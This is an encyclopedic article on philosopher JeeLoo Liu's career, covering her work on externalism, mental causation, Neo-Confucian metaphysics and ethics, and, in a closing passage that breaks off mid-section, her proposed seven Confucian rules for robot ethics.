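# JeeLoo Liu: Career and Work, from Chinese Philosophy to Robot Ethics

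## Education, career and work on the philosophy of mind

JeeLoo Liu (劉紀璐) is a professor of philosophy at California State University, Fullerton. She writes on the philosophy of mind and on Chinese philosophy, especially Confucian thinkers from the eleventh to the eighteenth century. Since 2017 she has also worked on robot ethics, which concerns how a machine that acts among people should decide what to do. According to Georgetown University's short biography, *JeeLoo Liu*, her main aim is to reconstruct "analytic Chinese philosophy".

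That aim partly explains how a scholar of old Confucian texts came to write about robots. In 2019 Liu discussed a book by Yong Huang, another interpreter of these thinkers, and praised its method of starting from a problem that philosophers face now and looking for a solution in ancient Chinese philosophy. The abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, calls this the right way to do comparative philosophy. Robots pose a problem of that kind, and Liu was already working on what Carnegie Corporation of New York's *JeeLoo Liu* describes as a moral program based on Confucian moral sentimentalism, the view that morality rests on feelings such as compassion and shame. She gave talks titled "Confucian Robotic Ethics" in Hong Kong and Macau in autumn 2017 and won a Carnegie fellowship for the project in 2019.

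### Some background

Analytic philosophy is the dominant style in English-speaking universities. Its practitioners define their terms explicitly and argue step by step, so that a critic can point to the exact premise that seems false. Liu applies this method to texts that are mostly sayings, dialogues and commentaries.

Confucius (551–479 BCE) taught that people become good by cultivating humaneness and propriety in their dealings with family, friends and rulers. Mencius added a theory of human nature in the fourth century BCE. He held that everyone is born with four moral sentiments (commiseration, shame and disgust, respect and deference, and the sense of right and wrong), which grow into virtues if people cultivate them. The Neo-Confucians, who revived this philosophy from the eleventh to the eighteenth century, gave its ethics a metaphysical basis. They held that all things consist of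 qi, a vital energy, and that the world's order, which they called principle (li 理), is also the standard of morality.

Many interpreters classify Confucian thought as virtue ethics, which starts from good character. The two main rival theories start from duty and from consequences. Someone who finds a lost wallet might ask whether there is a duty to return it, or whether returning it would have the best consequences. A virtue ethicist asks what an honest and considerate person would do, and how to become such a person.

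Functionalists in the philosophy of mind define a mental state by its causes and effects, and leave open what it consists of. On this view, pain is the state that injuries cause and that makes a person wince or say "ouch". An octopus or a machine could also be in pain if something inside it had the same causes and effects.

### Education and career

Liu earned a B.A. in philosophy at National Taiwan University in 1980 and an M.A. there in 1984. Her website gives the title of her master's thesis as "On Wang Fuzhi's Notion of Reason in History"; Zhang Yung-Jun (張永儁) advised it. Wang Fuzhi (1619–1692) was a Neo-Confucian whose philosophy Liu has returned to ever since. She then went to the University of Rochester in New York State, where she earned a second M.A. in 1987 and a Ph.D. in 1993. Richard Feldman advised her dissertation, "On Individualism as a Theory of Content", which addresses a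 topic in the analytic philosophy of mind.

After a year as an adjunct instructor at the State University of New York at Geneseo, Liu became an assistant professor there in 1994 and an associate professor in 2001. She resigned in 2005 when she moved to California, and started again that year as an assistant professor at Fullerton. She was promoted to associate professor in 2008 and to full professor in 2013.

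Cal State Fullerton included Liu's curriculum vitae in a review of its philosophy department, and all the talks it lists from 1994 to the spring of 1999 are on mind and language. In July 1999 she returned to Wang Fuzhi with a paper in Taipei on whether human history is predestined in his cosmology. That year she also began to teach Chinese philosophy at Geneseo. She continued to work on the philosophy of mind, and attended summer seminars under two philosophers in that field, John Searle at Berkeley in 1996 and John Heil in St. Louis in 2006. Her two books on Chinese philosophy appeared in 2006 and 2017.

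Liu has held office in most of the North American organisations in her field. She was secretary and treasurer of the Association of Chinese Philosophers in North America (2006–2008), then vice president and then president (2010–2012). She became executive director of the International Society for Chinese Philosophy in 2017 and organised its 2019 conference in Bern. She was acting chair of her department at Cal State Fullerton in 2010–11 and chair from 2017 to 2020. The university's *Tenure Track Faculty* page now lists Ryan Nichols as chair and Liu as professor. The newest works on her department profile page, *JeeLoo Liu*, date from 2024 and include a pragmatist reading of the Neo-Confucian Wang Yangming.

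### Where the content of a thought comes from

The content of a belief is what the belief is about and how it presents that thing. Liu's dissertation was on individualism, the view that content depends only on what is in the thinker's head. Externalists hold that it depends partly on the thinker's surroundings or community. In *Twin-Earth Externalism Revisited*, Dierig frames the disagreement as whether two people with exactly the same internal bodily states must also have the same mental states, which externalists typically deny.

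Hilary Putnam gave the best-known argument for physical externalism, the version of externalism on which the physical environment matters. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ instead of H2O. In 1750, before chemists could tell the two compounds apart, a person on Earth and a double on Twin Earth each have a thought they would express as "water quenches thirst". Apart from the water in their bodies, the two are internally identical. Tobia, Newman and Knobe report that, on the standard philosophical answer, the liquid on Twin Earth is not water. So the person on Earth is thinking about water, while the double is thinking about something else.

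Tyler Burge's 1979 argument concerns the social environment. A man who has had arthritis for years comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor corrects him, since arthritis is by definition a disease of the joints. Now suppose that the same man, with the same body and inner history, had grown up in a community that differed only in using "arthritis" for such pains in the thigh as well. There he would say the same words and be right, because his word and the belief he expresses with it would concern a wider class of ailments.

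Philosophers have usually treated Putnam and Burge as allies against individualism, and Burge later used Twin Earth cases himself. In *Physical Externalism and Social Externalism*, Liu (2002) argues that Putnam's physical externalism and Burge's social externalism cannot be allied in this way, because they rest on incompatible theories of natural-kind words such as "water". Physical externalists need a theory of direct reference, on which "water" refers to a certain stuff whatever speakers believe about it. Social externalists need a description theory, on which "water" applies to whatever fits the description that the community accepts. Suppose that everybody on Earth, including experts, defined water as the clear, drinkable liquid that falls as rain. XYZ, the liquid found on Twin Earth, would then count as water under the description theory but not under the theory of direct reference.

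Whether the conclusion holds depends on how much each externalist has to claim. Nature could fix the content of some concepts and convention the content of others, or both could help fix the content of a single concept. The first view would remove the conflict for "water" and "contract", for example, but not for a word to which both arguments apply, and Liu sees the conflict in natural-kind terms in general. The second view is harder for Liu to rule out. Its defenders would have to explain which factor takes priority when nature and convention conflict, but they need not accept either theory of reference in its pure form.

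On the related question of proper names, Liu defended a description theory against Saul Kripke, the leading advocate of direct reference, in a 2013 paper on which she had given talks since the mid-1990s. She starts from Kripke's own puzzle about belief. A Frenchman who has read about "Londres" believes that it is pretty. Later he moves to an ugly part of London, without realising that it is the same city, and believes that London is not pretty. If a name contributes nothing to a belief except the city it stands for, this rational man seems to contradict himself. A description theorist can say that he connects different descriptions with the two names.

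### How thoughts can cause actions

Most philosophers of mind today are physicalists of some kind. Nonreductive physicalists hold that nothing exists over and above the physical world, but that psychological properties can't be reduced to physical ones and psychology explains behaviour in terms no other science can replace. Jaegwon Kim argued over several decades that this position is unstable. He relied on two modest premises. The first is the causal closure of the physical, which says that any physical event that has a cause has a physical cause. The second is that an event does not have two separate causes, each sufficient by itself.

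*A Nonreductionist's Solution to Kim's Explanatory Exclusion Problem* (Liu 2001) sets out Kim's argument in ten steps. To summarize the argument, let M be thirst and M* the decision to fetch a glass of water.

1. Mental properties supervene on physical ones. Whenever someone has M, there is a physical property P underneath it, and anything that has P must have M.
2. Suppose that M causes M*.
3. M* has a physical base of its own, P*. Once P* occurs M* must occur, whatever came before.
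4. So M can bring about M* only by bringing about P*.
5. But P, the brain state beneath the thirst, is already sufficient for P*.
6. If M causes P* as well, then either the physical world is not causally closed or P* has two sufficient causes at once.
7. Neither is acceptable, so the thirst does not cause the decision.

The same reasoning would apply to every thought. Kim adds the maxim that to be real is to have causal powers, so mental properties that cause nothing would not be real.

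Donald Davidson and Burge had tried to block the argument by separating causation from explanation. Even if there is only one chain of causes, they argued, psychologists and neuroscientists can describe it in different, equally good ways. Liu does not rely on this reply. She accepts Kim's claim that a causal explanation is true only if it names the actual cause, and looks for a way to meet that requirement without giving up psychology.

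Kim's own solution is to reduce mental states through functionalism. One defines pain by its causes and effects, finds the physical states that play that role in humans, octopuses and so on, and identifies pain with the whole set of these alternatives. Liu objects that pain is too easy an example. Defining the belief that Mr. Wang is a nice guy requires mentioning other beliefs and desires, each of which needs its own definition, so the analysis may never reach purely physical terms. Even if every mental state has a physical realisation, it does not follow that neuroscientists could restate psychology in their own vocabulary.

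Liu proposes an alternative called "holistic identity". She begins from Davidson's thesis that each mental event is identical with some physical event in the brain, but finds it hard to say which physical event that would be, or whether it lasts an hour or a millionth of a second. The same firing of neurons that leads one person to drink coffee might also have no such effect in another person's brain. Liu therefore compares a person's entire mental state at a moment, including inactive memories, fears and beliefs, with the entire state of that person's brain. A mental property and a neural property, both taken in relation to the whole system, are identical if anything that has one necessarily has the other. If the total brain state N1 leads to N2, then the total mental state M1 leads to M2, and these are one causal history under two descriptions, so the mental and physical causes do not compete.

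An example shows why this does not turn psychology into neuroscience. Two hotel guests love crabs, and there is a Crab House fourteen blocks away. A psychologist's rule that people who love crabs go where they can get them would predict that both will go. But both hate walking that far in the evening, both think of a taxi, and one has a deep fear of riding in a taxi alone, so only the other goes. Liu argues that with every such detail included, the mental description is as strict as the neural one. Psychologists drop most of the details to group people together, which is why their laws hold only "other things being equal". Neuroscientists simplify by brain region instead, and there is little reason to expect the two sets of categories to match.

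This is an ingenious answer, though Kim could accept much of it. Identity was one of the two solutions he allowed, and Liu explicitly accepts "ontological reduction" of the mental to the physical, rejecting only the reduction of one science to another. Her strict laws also have drawbacks. Each covers a single state of a single person, so it doesn't help predict anyone else's behavior. And the guest's whole mental state causes the trip to the restaurant, so it is unclear how much the love of crabs contributes.

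The proposal has a more serious internal difficulty. Holistic identity requires a one-to-one match between total mental states and total brain states, and in a footnote Liu accepts that mental properties understood this way cannot have several different physical realisations. But later in the article she argues against Kim that vastly different brain states can underlie the same total mental state. If so, having the mental state does not guarantee any particular brain state, and the identity fails in one direction. Liu could drop the later claim and base her case against theory reduction on the mismatch of categories alone.

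The article has had little direct influence. PhilPapers lists only one work that cites Liu, Moore's *Explanatory exclusion and mental explanation* (2016). The problem is still open, and philosophers reconsidered it in a volume in Kim's memory that includes *What's Wrong With Nonreductive Physicalism?* (2023).

Liu returned to the subject in 2008 with "From Realizer Functionalism to Nonreductive Physicalism", a paper for the World Congress of Philosophy in Seoul. It depends on a distinction between two kinds of functionalist. Some identify pain with the property of having some state or other that plays the pain role, while others identify it with the particular state that plays that role in a given creature, which in humans would be a brain state.

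### *Consciousness and the Self*

Liu and John Perry, who is known for work on the word "I", edited *Consciousness and the Self* (2011), a collection of ten new essays from Cambridge University Press. Liu wrote the introduction and no other chapter. In 2009 she had been faculty adviser to a symposium of the same title at Fullerton.

In the *Introduction*, Liu sets aside whether selves exist and asks how conscious life gives people the sense of having one. She lays out the problem through Descartes, Locke and Hume. Descartes found that he could not doubt his own existence while he was thinking, but this gives certainty only about the present moment. Locke extended the self through time, holding that a person is the same as the one whose past deeds they remember as their own. Hume looked inside and reported that he never found a self there, only particular perceptions of heat or cold, love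 or hatred. For Liu, Hume's report shows that the self seems to be both the one who looks and what is being looked for.

Three of the essays take up Hume's report. David Rosenthal replies that one can be aware of oneself by having a thought about oneself, not only through perception. Uriah Kriegel finds a faint self-awareness at the edge of every conscious experience. Jesse Prinz sides with Hume and denies that anyone experiences a subject behind the experiences. Perry's own chapter defends Sydney Shoemaker's principle, which Rosenthal gives up, that a person who feels a toothache can't be mistaken about whose toothache it is. Lucy O'Brien examines the everyday self-consciousness of someone who knows that others are watching, and relates it to shame, guilt, pride and embarrassment.

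The other contributors to Liu and Perry's volume write on self-knowledge and personal identity. Fred Dretske argues that people have no privileged evidence even that they think, since their friends and neighbours have equally good reasons to believe it. Alex Byrne suggests that we find out what we want by considering what is desirable in the world, and Eric Schwitzgebel suggests that we are poor judges of our own character and attitudes. Liu groups these three as externalists about self-knowledge. This differs from the externalism of Putnam and Burge, though it too directs attention away from the inner life. Shoemaker and Owen Flanagan close the volume with rival accounts of what makes someone the same person over time, Shoemaker's in the tradition of Locke and Flanagan's in that of William James.

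Joel Smith of the University of Manchester reviewed the collection for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, calling it "a good book" and saying that, unusually, he had read it from cover to cover. He found the contributors' references to one another's papers illuminating but noted that there were few.

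## Two books that read Chinese philosophy with analytic tools

Liu's two books on Chinese philosophy began as one project. In the late 1990s, when she was an assistant professor at Geneseo with few publications, she approached Jeff Dean, a philosophy editor at Blackwell, about writing an analytic introduction to the subject. They agreed that including the Neo-Confucians would make the book too long, so she left them for a sequel. The introduction appeared in 2006. The sequel took nearly ten years and came out in June 2017 with a copyright date of 2018.

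### The method and its critics

In the preface to *Neo-Confucianism* (2018), Liu says she wants to extract the philosophical core of the tradition and bring it into present-day debates, rather than write a history. She argues that philosophical ideas arise in particular circumstances, but that most of them grow out of concerns that people elsewhere share. Scholars in eleventh-century China asked whether human nature is good and what moral values rest on, and people still ask both questions. A later reader can therefore restate their answers in terms the scholars never had. Liu does not claim that the Neo-Confucians held today's theories, which would be an anachronism. She chose the analytic approach because of her training and does not claim that it is the only good one.

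Liu translates li 理 as "principle", where other translators have tried "reason", "law" and "coherence". The character contains the sign for jade, and the word originally meant to carve it. A good carver studies the lines in the stone, so li came to mean the veins of a thing, and later its pattern, order and norm. Liu draws on Greek philosophy to defend her translation. The Latin *principium* translated the Greek *archē*, "origin", which Aristotle applied to particular things. In this sense, the principle of a thing is what has to be in place for it to exist. Liu finds this very close to what the Neo-Confucians meant by li.

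Some Chinese scholars object to any such use of Western ideas. When Buddhism came to China, interpreters explained its foreign terms by matching them with familiar Daoist ones. Xiaogan Liu calls the modern practice "reversed matching of meaning" (fanxiang geyi 反向格義) because scholars now use foreign terms to explain native ones. The strictest critics hold that this maims the essence of Chinese thinking. JeeLoo Liu replies that these critics are committed to a kind of nationalism or essentialism, the view that Chinese philosophy has a purely Chinese lineage and only Chinese readers can understand it. She argues that the comparison helps outsiders begin to understand Chinese philosophy if the interpretation stays true to the text.

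This is a good answer to anyone who rejects Western terms altogether. A more moderate critic could accept it and still object that a particular Western concept brings in assumptions that a Chinese text lacks. Liu's own requirement that an interpretation be faithful to the text leaves room for this objection, which can only be settled case by case. California State University, Fullerton's *JeeLoo Liu, Ph. D* lists Chinese translations of both books, published in Taipei in 2021, and a second translation of *Neo-Confucianism*, published in Xi'an in 2022.

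### The introduction of 2006

Liu's *An Introduction to Chinese Philosophy* opens with the Yijing, or Book of Changes, an ancient divination manual that she regards as the source of Chinese cosmology. The rest of the first half covers seven thinkers: Confucius and his followers Mencius and Xunzi; Mozi, who taught universal love; the Daoists Laozi and Zhuangzi; and Hanfeizi, a theorist of state power. The second half covers four schools of Chinese Buddhism: Consciousness-Only, Huayan, Tiantai and Chan, better known by its Japanese name, Zen. Liu argues that Chinese Buddhists gradually moved away from the anti-realism of Indian Buddhism, and she considers this half of the book the more original.

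She usually quotes a passage and then rewrites it as an argument with numbered premises. Mencius, for example, says that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and pity. In Liu's version, this is the first premise of an argument that the beginnings of humaneness are part of human nature. A person who felt nothing would not refute the premise, Liu argues, because Mencius is only making a general claim, which allows for exceptions.

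One reviewer was not convinced, because a premise about "anyone" is plainly universal. The reviewer suggested a different defence, on which a person without such feelings is no longer human in the moral sense. In the later book Liu herself says that "human" in Mencius is a moral category, not a natural kind. This protects the premise from counterexamples. But if people who lack commiseration do not count as human, then humans have it by definition, and the example of the child at the well is no longer evidence about human nature.

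The same reviewer praised the clear analysis and up-to-date scholarship, but regretted the absence of the Neo-Confucians. The reviewer also thought some readers would struggle with terms like "asymmetrical relativism". A more serious criticism was that Liu's reconstructions occasionally contain a premise missing from the passage she quotes. The reviewer's example is the chapter on Mozi, where Liu takes universal love to require a radical change in our self-centred psychology. The reviewer thought that in practice Mozi was mostly asking people to stop harming one another, which would put him much closer to the Confucians than Liu allows.

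### Eight Neo-Confucians

*Neo-Confucianism* covers Zhou Dunyi, Zhang Zai, the brothers Cheng Hao and Cheng Yi, Zhu Xi, Lu Xiangshan, Wang Yangming and Wang Fuzhi. The first of its three parts is on metaphysics, the second on human nature and the basis of morality, and the third on how people cultivate virtue. Bin Song (2019), reviewing the book for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, ranked it among the greatest accomplishments of recent decades in English-language work on these thinkers.

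The eight Neo-Confucians all believed that one universal principle has many manifestations, which Cheng Yi and Zhu Xi compared to the moon and its reflections in rivers and lakes. In their view, qi has two forms, yin and yang, and everything contains some of both. Qi condenses into objects and thins out when they disintegrate, and differences in its purity help explain why some people are better or more intelligent than others. They also saw nature as good, because the seasons return and life goes on despite destructive storms, and they concluded that human beings have a mission to help life flourish.

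Liu and Song disagree about how this picture began. Zhou Dunyi wrote of a first state called wuji, literally "without limit", and interpreters have argued for centuries over whether he meant that the world came from nothing, as Daoists were thought to believe. Liu takes wuji to be an infinite chaos of undifferentiated qi, so that the world came from something. Song replies that this does not separate Zhou from the Daoists, because Liu accepts a reading of Laozi in which the cosmos also began as something undifferentiated. A Confucian needs a world that is ordered from the start, since that order is supposed to support humane values. Liu admits the similarity to Laozi, and Song seems to be right on this point.

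### Where morality comes from

Mencius held that each of four moral sentiments grows into a virtue: commiseration into humaneness, shame and disgust into righteousness, respect and deference into propriety, and the sense of right and wrong into wisdom. He called the sentiments sprouts and believed that people do evil when they fail to cultivate them.

Xunzi held nearly the opposite view. In his opinion people who simply follow their inborn nature behave badly, so society has to restrain them with rituals and rules of propriety. They can become good because they have reason and can learn, but goodness is something that human beings have made. Liu calls Mencius an internalist about morality and Xunzi an externalist. (This has nothing to do with externalism about the content of thoughts.)

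The Neo-Confucians sided with Mencius. They thought that a moral act must come from a person's own heart, and they were certain that there is one moral standard for everyone. If morality came from training, different societies could train their members to follow incompatible standards, and Liu concludes that cultural relativism is a natural extension of externalism. This conclusion is too quick, because all societies face the problem of living together peacefully, and it might turn out that only one set of rules solves it well. Liu later examined whether Xunzi was a moral realist or thought that people construct morality, in a 2019 article in Chinese.

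Zhu Xi also used the sentiments as evidence for his metaphysics. He argued that where there is a bud there must be a root, so if commiseration arises in us without effort, the principle of humaneness must already be inside us. Yong Huang, whose work Liu has discussed several times, points out that bad feelings arise in us too, and that a bad bud may well have a bad root. Rooney, in *Is metaethical naturalism sufficient?*, defends the weaker inference that if we have good reactions spontaneously, we have an inborn capacity for them. This inference is plausible, but people could have an equally inborn capacity for cruelty.

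### Does principle do anything?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zhu Xi*, scholars generally rank Zhu Xi (1130–1200) second only to Confucius in influence on Chinese philosophy, but Liu criticizes him sharply. On her account, all eight thinkers agree that qi causes what happens in the physical world. Zhu Xi adds that principle is separate from qi and ranks above it. But if qi already causes everything that happens, there is nothing left for principle to cause, and Liu concludes that Zhu Xi has made it "causally inert and ontologically irrelevant".

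Her reasoning resembles Kim's argument against nonreductive physicalism, with principle in place of the mind and qi in place of the brain. Liu answered Kim by arguing that the two supposed causes are the same, and in Chinese philosophy she likewise prefers thinkers who do not separate principle from qi. For Zhang Zai, principle is the pattern in the transformations of qi, and for Wang Fuzhi, it is the internal order of qi. Five of the twelve chapters are on these two philosophers. She calls Wang Fuzhi the most undeservingly neglected Neo-Confucian in the English-speaking world, and notes that the standard English anthology contains only a snippet of his twenty-odd volumes.

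The causal power of principle also matters to Liu for ethical reasons. In a 2007 paper on Confucian moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts, she described moral properties as natural and "causally efficacious", according to the abstract on PhilPeople. Principle would not meet this standard if it had no causal power.

Song replies that Zhu Xi changed his mind. At first he took principle to be the pattern in the movement of qi, which is close to the view Liu prefers. Later, in his debates with Lu Xiangshan, he described it as a single ultimate source that generates qi. In a third stage he used "principle" for both, and Song admits that Liu's criticism is fair there. An earlier critic, Cao Duan, had complained that a principle that depends on qi for its movement is dead. Song proposes keeping "principle" for the patterns and using Zhu Xi's term "supreme ultimate" (taiji)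 for the creative source.

This gives Zhu Xi a more coherent theory, and a source that generates the whole world is not inert. But Song reaches it only by separating two ideas that Zhu Xi came to treat as one. It is also unclear whether the source does anything more once qi exists. If it does not, Liu could raise the same objection about every later event.

Another possible defence of Zhu Xi starts from Liu's own account of principle as what must be in place for a thing to exist. The rules of chess do not move the pieces, but there would be no game without them. Principle could be indispensable in a similar way without being a cause, in which case "ontologically irrelevant" would be the wrong description. Scholars still disagree about whether Zhu Xi meant anything like this. In *Ng on Li 理*, a post on Ng Kai-chiu's work, Angle contrasts reading Zhu Xi's term as a "principle of existence",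 without which nothing can exist, with reading it as "pattern", which he and Justin Tiwald prefer.

Liu makes a similar objection to Zhu Xi's moral psychology. She says he generally treats human desire and heavenly principle as incompatible and has a low opinion of emotion, which leaves moral judgement unable to motivate anyone. Song quotes one passage in which Zhu Xi says that even human desire comes from heavenly principle, and another in which he describes love and respect as the form the virtues take when they become active, with commiseration running through all of them. Song suggests that when Zhu Xi attacks desire he mostly means selfish desire. These passages make it hard to call Zhu Xi hostile to the sentiments, even if he trusted them less than Wang Fuzhi did.

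Song traces such verdicts to Liu's method. Neo-Confucians discussed both what things fundamentally are and how to practise self-cultivation. Song says that two of them could argue fiercely about practice while holding much the same theory, so an analytic philosopher who expects precise doctrines may mistake a difference in emphasis for a difference in theory. For example, Liu says that for Lu Xiangshan and Wang Yangming principle lies in people's interactions with the world, while for Cheng Yi and Zhu Xi it belongs to a transcendent system. Song finds plenty of evidence that Cheng and Zhu also had human interactions in mind. This objection is better than the general complaint about Western categories because scholars can check it against the texts. It does not rule out drawing distinctions, and Song's own solution to the problem of principle depends on one.

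### Character and situation

Liu classifies Neo-Confucian ethics as a virtue ethics that aims at an ideal of human flourishing. The ideal is the sage, who sees what to do in every situation and never wavers. This ideal makes Neo-Confucian ethics an obvious target for the philosopher John Doris, who argued in *Lack of Character* (2002) that experiments in social psychology do not support the belief in robust character traits. In a 1973 experiment, most seminary students who were in a great hurry walked past a man slumped in a doorway, while most of those with time to spare offered help. Doris's view, known as situationism, is that situations, including trivial features of them, explain much of what people do. He recommends that we stop trying to cultivate character and instead look for situations that bring out good behaviour.

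Liu finds an early version of this criticism in Hanfeizi, who observed more than two thousand years ago that everyone praised Confucius's teaching but only seventy people became his devoted pupils. She takes the challenge seriously, and in the third part of the book she compares Neo-Confucian programmes of self-cultivation with modern psychology. She calls the Cheng brothers' ethics "globalist", Doris's term for the view, which he rejects, that people have stable and consistent traits. As Song notes, she applies the social-cognitive model of personality to Zhang Zai.

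Psychologists who use that model look for personality in how people interpret situations and in their goals and standards. They expect a person's behavior to vary with circumstances, but in a stable pattern. A student who walks past the man in the doorway may care about others but not have noticed that he needed help. Cultivation would then mostly mean training what people notice and care about, which fits the Neo-Confucian emphasis on lifelong practice.

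Virtue ethicists can use the model to give a reasonable answer to the claim that character does not exist, but it gives much less support to the idea that anyone could become a sage. A Neo-Confucian might reply that sages are rare and that experiments on ordinary students reveal little about them. But Hanfeizi's point would then apply, because an ideal that hardly anyone reaches is of limited use as a guide for everyone else.

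### Papers on Wang Yangming and Zhu Xi

Liu has since returned to two of the eight thinkers. In a 2024 paper in the *Asian Journal of Philosophy*, she defends Wang Yangming (1472–1529), whose moral theory she had called utopian and implausible in the book. Wang taught that the mind is principle and that nothing is outside the mind. A friend once pointed to flowering trees on a mountain and asked what they had to do with his own mind. Wang answered that the flowers and the friend's mind were both in silence before he looked at them, and that their colours became clear when he did.

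The historian Wing-tsit Chan thought this came close to subjective idealism, the view that things exist only in someone's mind. Liu disagrees, arguing that Wang accepted that things exist independently of us but not that their nature is independent of us. On her reading, trees are there whether or not anybody looks, but people divide the world into trees, mountains and so on for their own purposes. She draws on pragmatists such as William James and the later Putnam, who connect our picture of reality with human practices and values. Critics had also accused Wang of confusing facts with values. Liu answers with Putnam's argument that the two cannot be neatly separated, since even scientists need values to decide which truths are relevant.

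In *Integrating classical Chinese philosophy with (Kantian) pragmatist metaphysics*, Pihlström (2024), one of the pragmatists Liu draws on, welcomed the paper but warned against attributing Kantian or pragmatist ideas to thinkers from a very different culture. Another commentator made a more damaging criticism. To show that Wang believed in an independent world, Liu quotes his remark that people, animals and stones share one qi. Just before this, in lines that Liu's reading needs to explain, Wang says that even heaven and earth could not exist without the innate knowledge inherent in human beings. The commentator agrees that Wang was no subjective idealist, but thinks he may have believed in a universal mind on which everything depends.

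The paper on Zhu Xi belongs to a debate about moral realism. Huang (2023), in *Agent-Focused Moral Realism*, observes that realists have mostly defended objective facts about which actions are right. He uses Zhu Xi to argue instead for objective facts about which people are good, and says this version is easier to defend against the standard objections from Hume, G. E. Moore and J. L. Mackie. Hume held that no description of how things are entails how they ought to be. Moore argued that, whatever natural property someone equates with goodness, we can still sensibly ask whether things that have it are good. Mackie thought that objective values would be unlike anything else in the universe, and that moral disagreement between societies also counts against them.

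The Australasian Philosophical Review's *Call for Proposals for Open Peer Commentaries* (2022) named Liu as one of four invited commentators on Huang's article. Her reply, "The Trouble with Agent-Focused Moral Realism", examines whether Zhu Xi's theory, as Huang interprets it, overcomes these objections. David Copp, another of the four, had similar doubts. In *Yong Huang on Zhu Xi's Virtue Ethics and Naturalistic Moral Realism* (2023), he finds gaps in the argument that leave it unclear whether Zhu Xi was a realist, or a naturalist in the relevant sense. Huang answered his critics in *Agent-focused Moral Realism Defended* (2023).

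Liu can criticize Huang and still be a moral realist. She had developed her own Confucian moral realism in 2007, and she defended it in a paper, translated into Chinese in 2018, against Sharon Street's argument that evolution shaped our moral beliefs without regard to any objective moral truth.

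## Seven Confucian rules for robots

The version of "Confucian Robotic Ethics" that Liu presented in Hong Kong in October 2017 contained three rules for robots. A journal published a Chinese translation in 2018, and philosophers in China soon criticized it in print.

Carnegie funded the project the following year. According to Cal State Fullerton's *Philosophy Professor Named a Carnegie Fellow* (2019), the fellowship was worth up to $200,000, and Liu was the only one of that year's 32 fellows whose project focused on philosophy. She planned to use two years of leave to turn the research into a book. In her proposal, she said she needed to learn from AI designers whether building ethical codes into a machine was feasible. By the second year, according to Cal State Fullerton's *Designing Ethical Robots*, the book was about how to design sociable robots with self-awareness and a conscience.

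The paper itself grew from three rules to seven and appeared in 2023 as a chapter in the collection *Data Ethics: Building Trust*.

### How to build a moral machine

In *Confucian Robotic Ethics*, Liu (2023) asks which moral code would produce artificial moral agents that people would want in their society. These agents are machines that make moral decisions using built-in principles or traits, which they can cite to justify their actions. The code applies to the machines rather than to their engineers. Liu accepts that robots cannot have Mencius's four moral sentiments, but she thinks they could still count as moral agents, "albeit artificial", if they functioned according to Confucian principles.

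Liu called robots that make systematic ethical decisions and consider the consequences in advance "a remote dream". But she already thought the subject pressing, because designers can program a military drone to hold its fire when it detects civilians, or a care robot to forgo further treatment. AI agents now carry out long tasks with little supervision, and some of their choices affect other people.

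Liu borrows the distinction between top-down and bottom-up design from Allen, Smit and Wallach (2005). In top-down design, engineers choose an ethical theory, program its general rules and leave the machine to deduce what they require in each case. In bottom-up design, the machine develops its own moral code from the results of its actions, with rewards for good behaviour, much as children do. Allen and his colleagues doubted that a machine could learn to handle complex dilemmas this way.

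Liu proposes a hybrid approach in which designers give the robot fixed traits, its "virtues", and a large databank of what virtuous people have done or would do. The robot would use these examples to work out how to act in new situations. She argues that people could understand and predict a robot with stable traits more easily than one that calculates consequences.

### Asimov, Kant and the utilitarians

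Liu tests each code on two versions of the trolley problem. In the standard version, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a robot can pull a lever to divert it onto another track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge version, the robot can stop the trolley only by pushing a heavy man off a bridge into its path. Most people say they would pull the lever but not push the man.

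Under Isaac Asimov's First Law, from a 1942 science-fiction story, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. In both trolley cases the robot breaks this law whatever it does. Liu also cites an experiment by Alan Winfield and colleagues, in which a robot had to keep other robots, standing in for people, from falling into a hole. It succeeded when only one was in danger, but when two were, it wavered between them in almost half of the trials and saved neither. Liu concludes that such a robot needs a further rule for choosing between victims. Asimov later added a law that puts humanity above individual people, but Liu distrusts it because people have used the good of humanity to justify eugenics and ethnic cleansing.

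Kant's ethics seems well suited to machines, since Kant thought that only acts done from duty have moral worth, and a robot has no feelings to interfere with duty. Liu's first Kantian rule tells a robot to choose only options that could be a universal law for other robots. People can often judge this by intuition, but a robot would need to know what would happen if all robots acted the same way, and might be too paralysed to touch the lever. Her second rule, that a robot must never treat people merely as means, clearly forbids pushing the man.

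Liu also endorses Ryan Tonkens's objection that building a Kantian robot to serve people would violate Kant's ethics, because Kant's moral agents are free and everyone must respect them as ends in themselves. Liu's view that robots lack free will weakens this objection. Without free will, robots are not moral agents in Kant's sense, and their makers do not wrong them. A robot could follow Kant's rules without being a Kantian agent, just as Liu wants robots to follow Confucian rules without having Confucian sentiments.

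A utilitarian robot would choose the option that does the most good, or prevents the most harm, for everyone involved. In a 2016 study by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, participants agreed that a self-driving car should sacrifice its passengers when that would save more lives, but preferred a car that protects its passengers for themselves. Liu worries more that a robot without the feelings and self-interest that keep people from applying the theory fully might cause great destruction whenever it calculated that the benefits were larger.

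### The rules and the virtues behind them

Confucian ethics is not a system of rules, and Liu says that extracting rules from the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius, requires a liberal interpretation. Her seven rules are as follows.

| Rule | Virtue | What the robot must do |
|---|---|---|
| CR1 | Loyalty (*zhong*) | Fulfil its assigned role before anything else |
| CR2 | Reciprocity (*shu*) | Avoid imposing on people what they most dislike or least prefer, if it has other options |
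| CR3 | Trustworthiness (*xin*) | Always speak and act in a trustworthy way |
| CR4 | Righteousness (*yi*) | Assess each situation flexibly and make the decision that suits it best |
| CR5 | Humility (*gong*) | Always be humble in demeanour and speech |
| CR6 | Respectfulness (*jing*) | Respect its task and the people it talks to |
| CR7 | Humaneness (*ren*) | Help people to improve morally, unless this would violate CR1 or CR2, and refuse to help with projects that are immoral or bring out the worst in people |

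CR1 comes from Liu's 2006 introduction to Chinese philosophy, where she argued that loyalty in Confucius is directed at one's role, not at other people. A social role is also a moral assignment, and a loyal person does what it requires. Confucius's example is Ziwen, who became prime minister three times without showing joy, lost the post three times without resentment, and always informed his successor of his policies. Because artificial intelligence may become extremely powerful, Liu puts loyalty first and wants designers to give each robot a specific job. A care robot should care for its patient. It should not judge whether the patient's life is worth living or help with euthanasia. A self-driving car should protect its driver and must not hit a tree to save a school bus or several pedestrians.

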